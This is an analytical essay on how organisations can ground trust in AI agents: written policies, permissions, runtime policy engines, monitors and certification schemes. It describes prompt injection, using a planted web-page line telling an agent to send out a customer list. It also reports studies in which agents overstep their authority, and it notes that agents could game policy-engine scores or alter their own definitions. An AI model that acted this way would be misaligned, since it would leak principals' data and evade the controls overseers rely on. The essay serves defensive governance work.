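# Runtime evidence and static policy as grounds for trusting AI agents

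## What it means to trust an agent, and what the dispute is about

An AI agent is a system in which a language model completes a task by choosing and carrying out a sequence of actions with tools. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database query, a web browser, an email client or a command line. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, contrasts agents with traditional software, which executes fixed instructions, and with generative models, which answer a prompt with output that a person reviews and then uses or ignores. An agent plans its own steps and executes them at machine speed, with real consequences.

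Companies and public agencies have begun to let such systems act with their credentials, so an agent may read an organisation's records, send mail in its name and sometimes move its money. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A principal needs grounds for granting this authority, and can look to the rules, permissions and certificates that exist before the agent runs. It can also look to runtime evidence, which is what people observe of a deployed agent's behaviour, either by watching it act or from the records it leaves. During 2026 engineers, vendors and standards bodies argued over how much trust each can justify, often using the same words for different things.

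### One task, step by step

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses the example of an agent that writes a company's quarterly report to show why agents are hard to govern. In a simplified version, the agent has three tools, which let it query the customer database, fetch web pages and send email. A sales director types the request, and an ordinary program around the model, usually called the harness, passes it to the model with a short description of each tool. The model responds with the name of a tool and its parameters, such as a query for third-quarter revenue by customer. The harness runs the query, adds the result to the model's input and prompts it for the next step. The model might then request a competitor's pricing page, find no prices there and try another site. Eventually it calls the email tool with a recipient, a subject line and a body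 it has written.

The execution path is the ordered record of those steps, with their inputs and outputs. No one specifies it in advance, and a second run of the same request may produce a different one. Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths that range from a handful of steps to thousands. Earlier steps also affect later ones. The model still has the database results in its context when it writes the email, so a harmless query and a harmless email can together leak customer data, which inspecting either step alone would not reveal.

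Things can go wrong with this agent in two ways. The first is prompt injection, in which text in material an agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. Suppose a competitor's page contains a line telling any AI system that reads it to copy the customer list to an outside address. The model receives that line as more text, just as it received the director's request, and may act on it.

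Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour after someone has assessed it, caused by a new model, prompt, tool, data source or setting. It can be very hard to notice. As Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out, an edit to the description of a tool changes what the agent does without touching a line of code or a package version, and conventional tools for tracking software components do not look there. (Usage varies. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) applies "behavioral drift" to an agent that has begun to act outside its intended scope. An agent can do that with nothing about it having changed, and a changed agent can stay well inside its scope.)

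### Trust as a decision

Trusting an agent with a task means giving it authority for that task without being certain how it will use that authority. Trust in this sense is something the principal does, and it can be partial. The sales director might let the agent read revenue totals but not customer names, or let it draft the email but send the email herself.

An agent's trustworthiness is how reliably it does what its principal would want, including when a web page instructs it otherwise. Confidence in the surrounding controls concerns other components, such as a mail server that rejects outside addresses. A firm can sensibly give the quarterly report to an agent it considers gullible if the mail server will deliver that agent's messages only to three people in the finance department. The same firm can refuse payroll access to an agent with a spotless history because the report does not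 need payroll data. Oswal and Cadeddu similarly call alignment a property of the model and authority a property of the deployment, and they hold that even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits on what it may do.

Much of the writing on this subject uses "trust" to mean reliance without proof. Renee Davis, for example, contrasts "trusted computing" with "verifiable computing" in the SiliconANGLE guest column *Agents expose the limitations of trust* (2026), and asks whether trust is a sufficient principle at all. But if trust is a decision, evidence cannot replace it. Even with a complete and verified record of last quarter's run, the sales director still has to decide whether to trust the agent with this quarter's.

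### When someone writes a rule, and when a system checks it

"Static" causes more confusion than any other word in the argument. A static policy, strictly, is a rule or permission that someone fixes before the agent runs and whose verdict does not depend on what the agent has done so far. In looser usage any rule from before deployment is static, and runtime control is its opposite. That usage runs together the time at which somebody writes a rule and the time at which a system evaluates it. The report agent could be subject to all of these:

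| Rule | When someone writes it | When a system evaluates it | Does the path so far change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credential for the payroll database | Before deployment | Once, when an administrator issues credentials | No |
| Email to three named addresses only | Before deployment | At every email | No |
| No email outside the firm after a read of customer records | Before deployment | At every email | Yes |
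| No more web requests (an operator has noticed strange traffic) | During the run | At every later web request | No, though the path prompted the rule |

The rule against sending outside email after reading customer records was written before the agent started, like every other rule on the list. But to apply it, a system needs a record of what the agent has just done. Kaptein and colleagues build their whole framework on written rules of this sort, which a system evaluates against the agent's path at each step. Koch's *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) likewise treats design-time constraints and runtime mediation as layers of a single method, with governance standards as the starting point for both.

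Runtime evidence also depends on written rules. Suppose a log shows that an agent sent 4,000 customer names to an address outside the company. Whether that is a violation depends on a rule, since it would be routine for an agent that supplies a mailing house. Computer Weekly's *When your biggest security risk has never signed a contract* describes a harder case, in which an agent reconciling accounts meets an error it cannot explain and starts querying the profiles of wealthy customers to resolve it. Every call uses valid access, so the behaviour counts as wrong only against a statement of what the agent was there to do. The article proposes registering that purpose in advance, which amounts to another written rule, and granting access only to requests that fit it. Software that flags unusual behaviour needs a rule too, because somebody has to decide how unusual is too unusual, and some unusual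 behaviour, such as visiting a new competitor's website, is fine.

### The case for runtime evidence

With those terms in place, the argument that a principal should rest its trust mainly on runtime evidence needs four premises.

1. When someone writes an agent's policy, nobody can yet list the actions the agent will take.
2. A judgement made before deployment covers only the versions and conditions that the assessor examined.
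3. Observers can see what a deployed agent does accurately, and in time to act.
4. An agent's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour well enough to base authority on it.

The claim about unlisted actions has the most support. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that a reader of a conventional program can find every call it makes to other systems, whereas an agent's model chooses the action and composes its parameters at runtime. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats the consequence for permissions as an open problem. In its draft for public comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how anyone can establish "least privilege", granting only the permissions a task needs, when they cannot fully predict which actions the task will require.

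The premise is easy to overstate, because the sales director does know that her agent has three tools and no others. She cannot list which records it will read, whom it will email, or in what order. Oswal and Cadeddu also accept that some agents have a small, fixed set of actions that is known beforehand. They consider simple checks inside such an agent's own process sufficient if it also stays within one organisation's systems and no third party will ever need proof of what it did.

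The point about versions and conditions follows from drift. An assessor who tested the report agent in September has no findings about the model its supplier swapped in during October. Advocates of runtime evidence tend to raise this as an objection to certificates, but it applies equally to track records, because ten clean reports under the old model are also observations of the old model.

Observers can see accurately and in time only if their instruments work, and instruments can fail. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that in their own system, a component meant to verify records verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. An accurate log can also come too late, as when it reveals the leaked customer list an hour after the leak.

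Only some uses of the evidence require predicting the agent's conduct. A gate can check each email before it is sent without any forecast, but a principal who wants to give the agent more freedom because its last ten reports went well needs one. If the agent's choices are too open for any policy author to foresee, its earlier choices may also be a poor guide to later ones. Part of the answer is that frequencies can be stable even when individual outcomes are unpredictable, as with the proportion of sixes over a thousand throws of a die. This holds as long as nobody swaps the die or interferes with the throw. Similarly, an agent's record is a good guide only if the agent doesn't drift and no outsider manipulates it through prompt injection.

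### The rival case

The opposing argument starts from irreversible harm. The company cannot recall a customer list once it reaches a stranger's inbox. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that agents with broad access may delete entire datasets or codebases. Before the report agent first acts, the company has no runtime evidence of how it handles this task, and an irreversible mistake may well come without any earlier warning. A principal who cannot accept such an outcome therefore has to prevent it beforehand by denying the agent the means to cause it.

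A firm limit also holds whatever the agent attempts. If the mail server refuses every outside address, the agent cannot send a message to one, whether it tried because of poor reasoning, a changed model or an instruction hidden in a web page. Such a limit does not require anyone to foresee what an agent will try, so the less predictable agents are, the stronger the reason to have one.

Such a limit needs an enforcement point, a component that an action must pass through and that can block it before it takes effect. The chip maker NVIDIA, in a developer article that features its own OpenShell software, argues that the harness is a poor place for this component, because developers build harnesses to be modified and a modifiable layer cannot reliably guard against its own modification. NVIDIA argues that the boundary has to be in place when the agent launches and has to hold regardless of which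 model or harness runs above it. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* says that "visibility alone does not control" behaviour, and calls for systems to deny any request outside the agent's role.

The rival case also has weaknesses. Limits work only if they are built well, and NIST concedes that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may gain unintended privileges by exploiting a vulnerability or finding an orphaned credential, one that nobody manages any longer. The agent also needs some authority to do anything useful. The report agent has to read customer data and send email, and as Kaptein and colleagues observe, an agent with both permissions has everything it needs to leak the data. Restricting the recipients reduces that risk, but if one legitimate recipient is an outside auditor, some risk remains even when the agent stays within its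 limits.

### Where the parties stand

Few people in this dispute hold either position in its pure form. Oswal and Cadeddu are the bluntest. They claimed in August 2026 that governing agents is a runtime problem, because agents may exist only for the length of a task, they select their own actions, and anyone who can call a programming interface can create one without telling the security team. But their remedy is a written policy. Their system checks each proposed action against the policy before the action takes effect and refuses anything the policy does not permit. By "runtime" they mean when the policy is evaluated. They work for Aurite AI, which builds this kind of system, and they disclose that they have a few private pilots and no measured outcomes, so they argue for a design but give no evidence that it reduces harm.

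Najwa Aaraj puts more weight on proof. In *Technology Innovation Institute*, a June commentary in Fortune named after the research institute she heads, Aaraj (2026) writes that "trust has to be validated at the moment of execution". She separates assurance, a claim about expected behaviour, from evidence, a means of validating actual behaviour. Her example is a finance agent that updates vendor records and routes payments. A policy may confine the agent to approved records, but the policy's existence is not evidence that the agent kept to them. This is correct, but narrower than it first appears. She mainly wants to verify, with signed records among other means, whether the agent stayed within its approved limits, which somebody must have set first. She also places verification alongside the systems that enforce policy and says that neither alone achieves the same level of trust as the two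 together.

NIST leans towards limiting what agents can do. Its August post recommends tightly scoped authority and, for agents that run on a user's machine, a hardened environment that constrains them from the outset. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST's October 2026 design tenets separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. The tenets also call for observation, through a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter.

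All three would use observation to check whether limits held. Oswal and Cadeddu would also use it, in part, to loosen them. Their system logs each refused attempt at an action the policy does not define, and an operator who sees the entry can decide to define it. The operator can learn from this what the agent's work seems to require, but gets no reason to think the agent will do the work safely. Neither they nor Aaraj argues that an agent should be given wider authority because of a good record.

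## Written rules and permissions: what can be settled in advance

Suppose the sales director wants to ensure, before her report agent runs, that it will never email customer data to an outsider. She can write that instruction in the agent's prompt. The IT department can deny the agent permission to send outside email at all. Or somebody can write a rule that blocks outside email once the agent has read customer records. All three are in place before the agent starts, but only the denied permission and the rule can stop an email.

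### Instructions in a prompt

An instruction is part of the text that a model reads as input. Most agents have standing instructions, called the system prompt, which a developer writes and the harness places ahead of every request. The instruction "never send customer data outside the company" makes a leak less likely, because developers train models to follow instructions. But if the model calls the email tool anyway, the instruction doesn't stop the harness from sending the message. Kaptein and colleagues describe an instruction as changing the probability of each path without removing any.

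Agents overstep even when nobody attacks them. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that an agent can complete within its authority, but where a shortcut outside that authority looks useful. One task asks for a follow-up email. The contact record in front of the agent is enough to write it, but the agent can also search private sales history and a manager's mailbox for more material. Nothing blocks the shortcut. The most capable of the 13 models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 92% of the tasks and overstepped in 57% of runs. (The "drift" in the paper's title is this overstepping, not a change in the agent.)

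The tool results contain remarks that make the extra step look natural, so these are not rates for ordinary office work. Some tasks explicitly prohibit the shortcut, while others rely on norms that a careful professional would know. The work usually didn't require overstepping, since on 86% of the tasks analysed at least one run succeeded without it. However, a human auditor who checked 20 of the tasks found a feasible compliant path in only 14.

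Low rates of overstepping also need careful interpretation, because an agent that does very little will break very few rules. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs, but it completed just 27% of the tasks. When Cao and colleagues put one Qwen model in a harness that plans first and executes afterwards, overstepping fell from 61% to 8%. But among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

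Instructions can't guarantee that an agent won't do something, but they are still worth writing. They can cover matters of tone and judgement that nobody knows how to express as a rule, and they reduce how often the other controls are needed.

### Permissions

A permission determines which tools or data an identity may use. Under role-based access control, administrators attach permissions to roles, such as "sales analyst", and assign the roles to people or programs. A tool allowlist is a simpler control that lists the tools the harness will run for a given agent. The principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, is to grant only the permissions needed for the job.

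Under least privilege, an administrator could give the report agent a view that returns revenue by region and contains no names, instead of access to the whole customer database. The agent then could not leak the customer list, even if it read a web page with instructions to do so. But the director asked for revenue by customer, so the agent needs the names, and least privilege does not restrict what an agent does with data it needs for the job.

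Permissions control which data reaches an agent, but not what the agent infers from it. TechRadar's *AI agents are about to make access control obsolete*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of the security company Token Security, gives a hypothetical example of a retailer's sales assistant with no access to personal data. When asked which customers are likely to cancel, the assistant combines activity logs, support tickets and purchase histories to produce a list of specific people. The example supports a weaker conclusion than the headline. The access controls worked as configured, but whoever configured them had overlooked how easily tickets and purchases identify people.

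### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Kaptein and colleagues offer a single framework for permissions and for rules that depend on the path. They write each policy as a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A component called the policy engine evaluates this function before the harness carries out each action. The inputs are:

- A, the agent's identity, along with whatever the firm has registered about it, such as its purpose, owner, risk class and tools, and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of its definition.
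- P, the path so far. Each step in it has a type, an input and an output.
- s*, the action the agent proposes. It has a type and an input, but no output yet.
- Σ, facts that the engine keeps about all of the firm's agents together, such as which of them have read confidential deal data.

The function returns the probability that carrying out s* would violate the policy. Kaptein and colleagues require it to be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the result.

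Most rules depend on only a few facts from the path. The engine can keep a short running summary of facts such as the most sensitive data read so far, whether a person has given approval, and how many steps the agent has taken. The rule about outside email needs only one yes-or-no entry, which records whether the agent has read customer records.

Access control is the case in which the function uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, not the path, the shared facts or the action's content. It returns 0 if the type is on the agent's list of allowed actions and 1 otherwise. A rule that permits email to three named addresses falls between access control and rules that depend on the path, since it uses the recipient but not the path.

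The framework comes with eight example policies:

| Policy | What the engine checks | Inputs used | Can it run before the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | The agent's definition matches its registered hash | A | Yes |
| Documentation | Purpose, owner and risk class are on file | A | Yes |
| Time restriction | The time falls within permitted hours | A | Yes |
| Personal data check | A classification step comes before any use of personal data | P, s* | No |
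| Approval | A person has approved before a high-risk agent acts externally | A, P, s* | No |
| Data exfiltration | How sensitive the data read so far is, when the agent sends something out | P, s*, Σ | No |
| Information barrier | The agent has not touched both sides of a barrier | A, P, s*, Σ | No |
| Execution bounds | How many steps the agent has taken | P | No |

Three of the eight can therefore run before a task starts, but for two of them the early check establishes only that the condition held at the start. A task that begins five minutes before closing time can run past it, and an agent that can write code might alter its own definition halfway through.

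The engine combines the policies into one score for the proposed step, the probability that the step violates at least one of them:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)

The symbol ∏ means the engine multiplies together the terms (1 − π) for all the policies. Depending on v, the engine allows the action, blocks it and ends the task, or steers the agent, for instance by pausing until a person approves.

An engine that blocked everything would permit no violations but would be useless, so Kaptein and colleagues add a risk budget, B. The firm tries to get as much useful work as possible from all its agents while keeping the expected sum of their tasks' final scores at or below B. A budget of 0.1 means the firm tolerates an average of 0.1 violating tasks at any moment.

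The paper describes an engine built by Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated, but it reports no experiments and gives no measurements of the engine. Agents call the engine for a verdict before each step. By the paper's own standard, this is enforcement only if an agent cannot skip the call.

### A worked score

Suppose the firm grades its data on a scale up to 5, and customer records are a 3. The report agent has read them, has taken 20 steps out of an allowed 100, and now proposes an email to an outside address. The data exfiltration policy divides the highest sensitivity read by the top of the scale, which gives 3/5 = 0.6. The execution bounds policy gives 20/100 = 0.2. If the other policies all return 0, then:

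v = 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68

Read literally, a v of 0.68 means there is a 68% chance that sending this email breaks a rule. Neither input justifies that reading. The 0.6 is a ratio of labels. If the firm moved to a ten-point scale and graded customer records 7, the policy would return 0.7 and v would rise to 0.76, with no change to the email. If 0.6 were a calibrated probability, about sixty of every hundred emails with that score would be violations, but nobody has counted how many are.

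The 0.2 should be zero if it is meant as the probability of a violation, because the rule allows 100 steps and the email comes at step 21. The policy actually measures how close the agent is to its limit, which may be worth knowing but is a different quantity. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem. Solving it would take a large collection of recorded paths in which people have marked the real violations, and none exists yet at the necessary scale. For now, Kyvvu's engine treats the scores as grades of severity.

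The multiplication also assumes that violations of different policies are independent. Even if 0.6 and 0.2 were sound probabilities, the chance of at least one violation could be anywhere from 0.6, if every breach of the second policy also breaches the first, to 0.8, if the two never coincide. Policies that react to the same fact are unlikely to be independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 for the same outside email produce a combined score of 0.65. If all ten measure the same risk, the score should be 0.1, and the engine would be far too strict. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large set of policies can block actions that no single policy would block.

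The same assumption, that failures are independent, is more dangerous when somebody uses it to estimate how much protection several safeguards provide together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested it in 18,000 trials in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the trials in which at least one failed. Anyone who multiplied the failure rates of an agent and a same-model reviewer would therefore be relying on protection that the reviewer barely provides. The experiment concerns agents rather than written rules, but it matters wherever a firm uses a model to judge whether a rule has been broken.

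The budget also uses only the score of a task's last step, which can hide a riskier step before it. Suppose the engine allows the outside email at 0.68, and the agent then saves a copy of the report in a company folder and finishes. Saving a file sends nothing out, so the exfiltration policy returns 0. The step count gives 0.21, so the task enters the budget at 0.21, even though it may have leaked the customer list one step earlier. Using the highest score along the path would avoid this.

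None of these problems affects policies that return only 0 or 1. The combined score is then 1 if any policy returns 1 and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't depend on calibration or independence. Six of the eight examples are of this type, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies in practice to be too. The framework is sound as a way to write yes-or-no rules about paths, but it is still a proposal as a way to measure risk.

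### Could a permission do the same job?

Permissions set in advance can sometimes enforce a policy whose violation depends on earlier steps, although Kaptein and colleagues claim that such a policy can be enforced only at runtime. Suppose a firm forbids any agent to read customer records and afterwards email an outsider. The firm could decide that no agent may have both access to the records and the ability to send outside email. No agent could then break the rule, so the firm could enforce it without tracking what each agent had done earlier.

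The separation also forbids actions that the path rule permits. The report agent could no longer send an outside auditor a summary of public prices, even in a run where it never opened the database. It also could not email a supplier first and read customer records afterwards. A permission can therefore enforce the path rule, but only by enforcing a stricter one. The claim is still true in a narrower form, which is that a system has to know the path in order to block all the violating paths and no others.

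A stricter rule is sometimes better. The path rule works only if the engine detects every read of customer records and the records are labelled correctly. If an agent writes and runs a script, the engine may register a single step while the script queries the database and posts the results to a website. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also assume that agents do not plan around the engine, but an agent that could see its own scores might learn to stay just under the threshold. Separation avoids these problems because the agent lacks one of the necessary credentials. Losing some harmless reports may be acceptable when the firm could never recover a leaked customer list.

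Separation also has to cover groups of agents, because an agent with database access could pass its findings to one with email. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a rule for when one agent calls another. The called agent can use only the tools that both are allowed, and it works under the stricter of their two security profiles. A database agent and an email agent have no tools in common, so under this rule neither could use the other to get around the separation.

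### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Computer scientists studied the limits of runtime enforcement long before language models. In "Enforceable Security Policies" (2000), Fred Schneider considered mechanisms that observe a program's steps and halt it when its next step would break a policy. He proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which roughly require that some bad thing never happens.

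A safety property has to meet three conditions. First, each run can be judged by itself, without comparing it with other runs. Second, once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right. Third, every violation shows after a finite number of steps. These conditions are needed because a monitor at step 20 has only those 20 steps to go on. If a bad start could still turn out well, the decision to halt would depend on steps that haven't happened yet.

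The rule against sending outside email after reading customer records passes all three tests. The requirement that the report eventually reach the finance department does not, because however long the agent delays, it could still send the report at the next step. Halting the agent would not help. With a deadline, the failure can be detected once the deadline passes, but a monitor that can only stop the agent still cannot get the report delivered.

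Schneider's result also excludes information flow, which matters more here. The director wants no outsider to learn anything from the customer records. An email reveals something about those records if it would have read differently had the records been different, and checking this requires comparing several runs. The path rule only approximates the director's aim. It blocks even a thank-you note to a supplier if the agent has already consulted the database, so it has the same fault as the separation of permissions, though to a smaller degree. The retail assistant that worked out who was about to cancel presents the same difficulty, because no single step was forbidden and the harm lay in what the finished list revealed.

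The theorem limits what a monitor can enforce, but it does not guarantee that a monitor can enforce every safety property, because the monitor must also be able to see the relevant step and stop it. The theorem also does not cover methods that analyse or rewrite a program before it runs, though these help less with an agent because no one can determine its future actions by inspecting the model. Schneider's monitors can only halt a program, while systems built for agents have more options, such as asking a person or substituting a different action.

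### Rule enforcers under test

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is one of the first such systems for language-model agents. Each rule consists of a triggering event, one or more conditions to check, and a response. For example, when a payments agent is about to make a transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, require the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a prepared action, or have the model reconsider. The software hooks into LangChain, a widely used harness, and checks the rules before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. Conditions can depend on the whole path, although most of the published examples concern only the action about to happen.

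Wang and colleagues first tested it on an agent that writes and runs code, using 25 categories of risky request with 30 cases each. They report that it caught over 90% of the unsafe code. But their category counts add up to 422 attempts to run code, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% after excluding two categories in which the code the agent ran lacked the requested flaw. Most of the remaining misses involved side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged 3 of 25 attempts. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs themselves and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

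They then tested it on an agent that controls a robot doing household tasks. They gave the agent ten categories of dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. It carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category without rules, and none in any category with them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, so it completed about 7% fewer of them. Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds, in runs that averaged 10 to 25 seconds, but a rule that asks for confirmation also has to wait for the person to answer.

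People wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the perfect score shows only that rules work against dangers their writers already had in mind. A second experiment is a better guide to unfamiliar cases. In it, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the risky cases. On the rest, its rules caught 87% of the risky code. For the household robot, Wang and colleagues report a recall of 71%, so the rules missed 29% of the hazards. Some rules protected only the system files that had appeared in the examples and left similar files open. Another banned all pouring, which protects a laptop from spills but also stops the robot from watering houseplants.

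Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, distinguishes hard rules from soft ones. A hard rule, typically a spending limit or a ban on certain tools, must hold at every step, and a single breach counts as a failure of the contract. The agent may break a soft rule, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers within a set number of steps, k. Using terms Schneider helped establish, Bhardwaj classes hard rules as safety properties and soft rules as a bounded form of liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. With a fixed k, though, a monitor can detect a failure to recover after k steps, so soft rules are also safety properties.

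Simple arithmetic supports allowing an agent to recover from breaches. An agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each step, independently of the other steps, completes 100 steps without a breach only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If it recovers from 95% of its breaches, the chance that no breach goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95. This is a good reason to tolerate lapses in tone. But an agent can't undo the leak of a customer list, so for rules about irreversible breaches the 37% figure still applies unless something blocks the action itself.

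Bhardwaj tested the contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models. The agents complied with hard rules 88% to 100% of the time, and the checks added less than 10 milliseconds per action. Only the top of that range meets the definition of hard rules, which must never fail. The failures may occur because some hard rules concern the state an agent has reached, such as whether it has already given out personal data, and a check on that state comes too late to prevent the step that led to it. Bhardwaj also reports that the contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This difference is to be expected, because an agent without a contract has nothing to detect violations with. The headline results do not include the number of legitimate tasks lost.

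Later work in 2026 mostly aims to make the rules more expressive or harder to tamper with. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and checks the sequence of tool calls against each contract. Its contracts separate what the agent must do from what its surroundings must supply. For example, a refund agent must stay within the authorised limit, assuming the company's policy service has supplied that limit. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has the owner cryptographically sign each version of the rules so that nobody can change them undetected.

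Tripathi and colleagues report that their system intervened on 94.8% of the events that violated policy, missing about one in nineteen, and that the agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. To tell how many tasks were lost because of the system, we would need to compare that completion rate with the rate for the same agents running without it.

One of their rules partly addresses a problem that Schneider's monitors cannot solve, which is getting an agent to deliver something. As an agent uses up its budget without producing any lasting output, the system narrows its permitted actions to those that create some, such as writing a draft or saving a checkpoint. In their evaluation, this eliminated the cases in which an agent used its whole budget without leaving any output, though the quality of that output still depends on the model.

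## Certification and testing before deployment

If the sales director's company bought its report agent from a vendor, she cannot inspect the model or the code around it, so she has to rely on someone else's examination, such as a certification. A certification is an assessor's judgement, made at a stated time, that a system or its maker meets a standard. Vendors use the word for examinations of very different things, so a buyer who sees "certified" needs to find out what the assessor examined.

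### What the assessor examines

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible for it and how staff assess and review its risks. AIUC-1, which the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, covers a particular agent. The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against legal requirements, for systems it classes as high-risk.

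| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | AI Act conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | An accredited certification body | An auditor checks the controls; AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate | The provider itself for most listed uses; an independent body for some systems |
| What they examine | The organisation's management of AI | One agent, with its tools and safeguards | One high-risk system, for a stated purpose |
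| How long the result stands | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | 12 months, with outside tests at least every three months | No fixed end for a self-assessment; at most four or five years for an independent body's certificate |
| What a new model does to it | Nothing, if the organisation follows its own procedures | The vendor's change procedure applies, and outside testers return within three months | The provider needs a new assessment if the change is a "substantial modification" |

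A buyer learns little about any one agent from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A company could hold the certificate and still run an agent that leaks customer lists, as long as staff had assessed the risk and dealt with the leak as their procedures require.

AIUC-1 comes closer to what the sales director wants to know. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes the steps in *What is AIUC-1* (2026). AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and help close them. AIUC then tests the agent with prompt injections and other attacks, and the auditor examines the evidence. The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

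AIUC included the July 2026 text of its AIUC-1 standard with *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The text requires outside experts to test an agent's tool calls at least every three months, looking for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's scope. For the report agent, a tester might plant an instruction in a web page and see whether the agent emails customer names to a stranger. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page from Fin, which sells customer service agents, describes the quarterly tests as a condition of keeping the certificate.

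The arrangement has an obvious conflict of interest, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. This gives AIUC a real incentive to be strict, but only about the harm it has insured. The auditor is a separate firm, and Schellman stresses that it does no consulting. However, the vendor chooses the auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business.

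Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit for certification. A buyer should therefore ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Marketing can obscure these limits. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a sales page from the British standards company, promotes the certificate as a way to show that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment", but AIUC itself told the Board that certification ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria and should not imply a guarantee of safety.

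### Legal assessment and its dates

Most office agents, including the report agent, fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, but the rules do cover an agent that screens job applicants, because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. For most uses on that list, the provider assesses its own system. An independent assessor, known as a notified body, takes part in assessing some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

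The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Papers from early 2026, such as that of Kaptein and colleagues, give August 2026 as the starting date, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

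Once the duties apply, a provider will have to repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains the test. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. A customer who makes such a change becomes the legal provider and must assess the result.

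In one of CERRE's examples, a vendor replaces the model inside a retailer's recruitment tool with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Whether the law then requires a new assessment depends on what the vendor wrote in the original one. CERRE points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice about how broadly to define the original assessment. A vendor that described a planned series of model updates might avoid a new assessment, as long as the updates stayed within the limits of the risks originally assessed. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a routine update.

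The test also depends on someone having declared a purpose. A general office assistant has no assessed baseline to compare a change against. If its supplier adds planning and tools, it may start contributing to high-risk purposes such as ranking job candidates, even though nobody deployed it for them. CERRE finds the Act's rule on changed purposes ill-suited to purposes that emerge from the system's own behaviour. This is the legal version of the claim about unlisted actions, since a provider cannot declare a use that nobody foresaw.

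The US state of Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, from 2028. Buyers may learn something from these audits about the company behind a model, but the audits will not cover the tools, prompts and permissions that another company adds to turn the model into an agent.

### Runtime evidence within the schemes

Certificates already require a good deal of runtime evidence, which people who contrast the two tend to overlook. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. One purpose of these logs is to identify situations that may create a risk or lead to a substantial modification, so that people can tell when an assessment no longer fits the system. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use,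 and to evaluate whether the system still complies.

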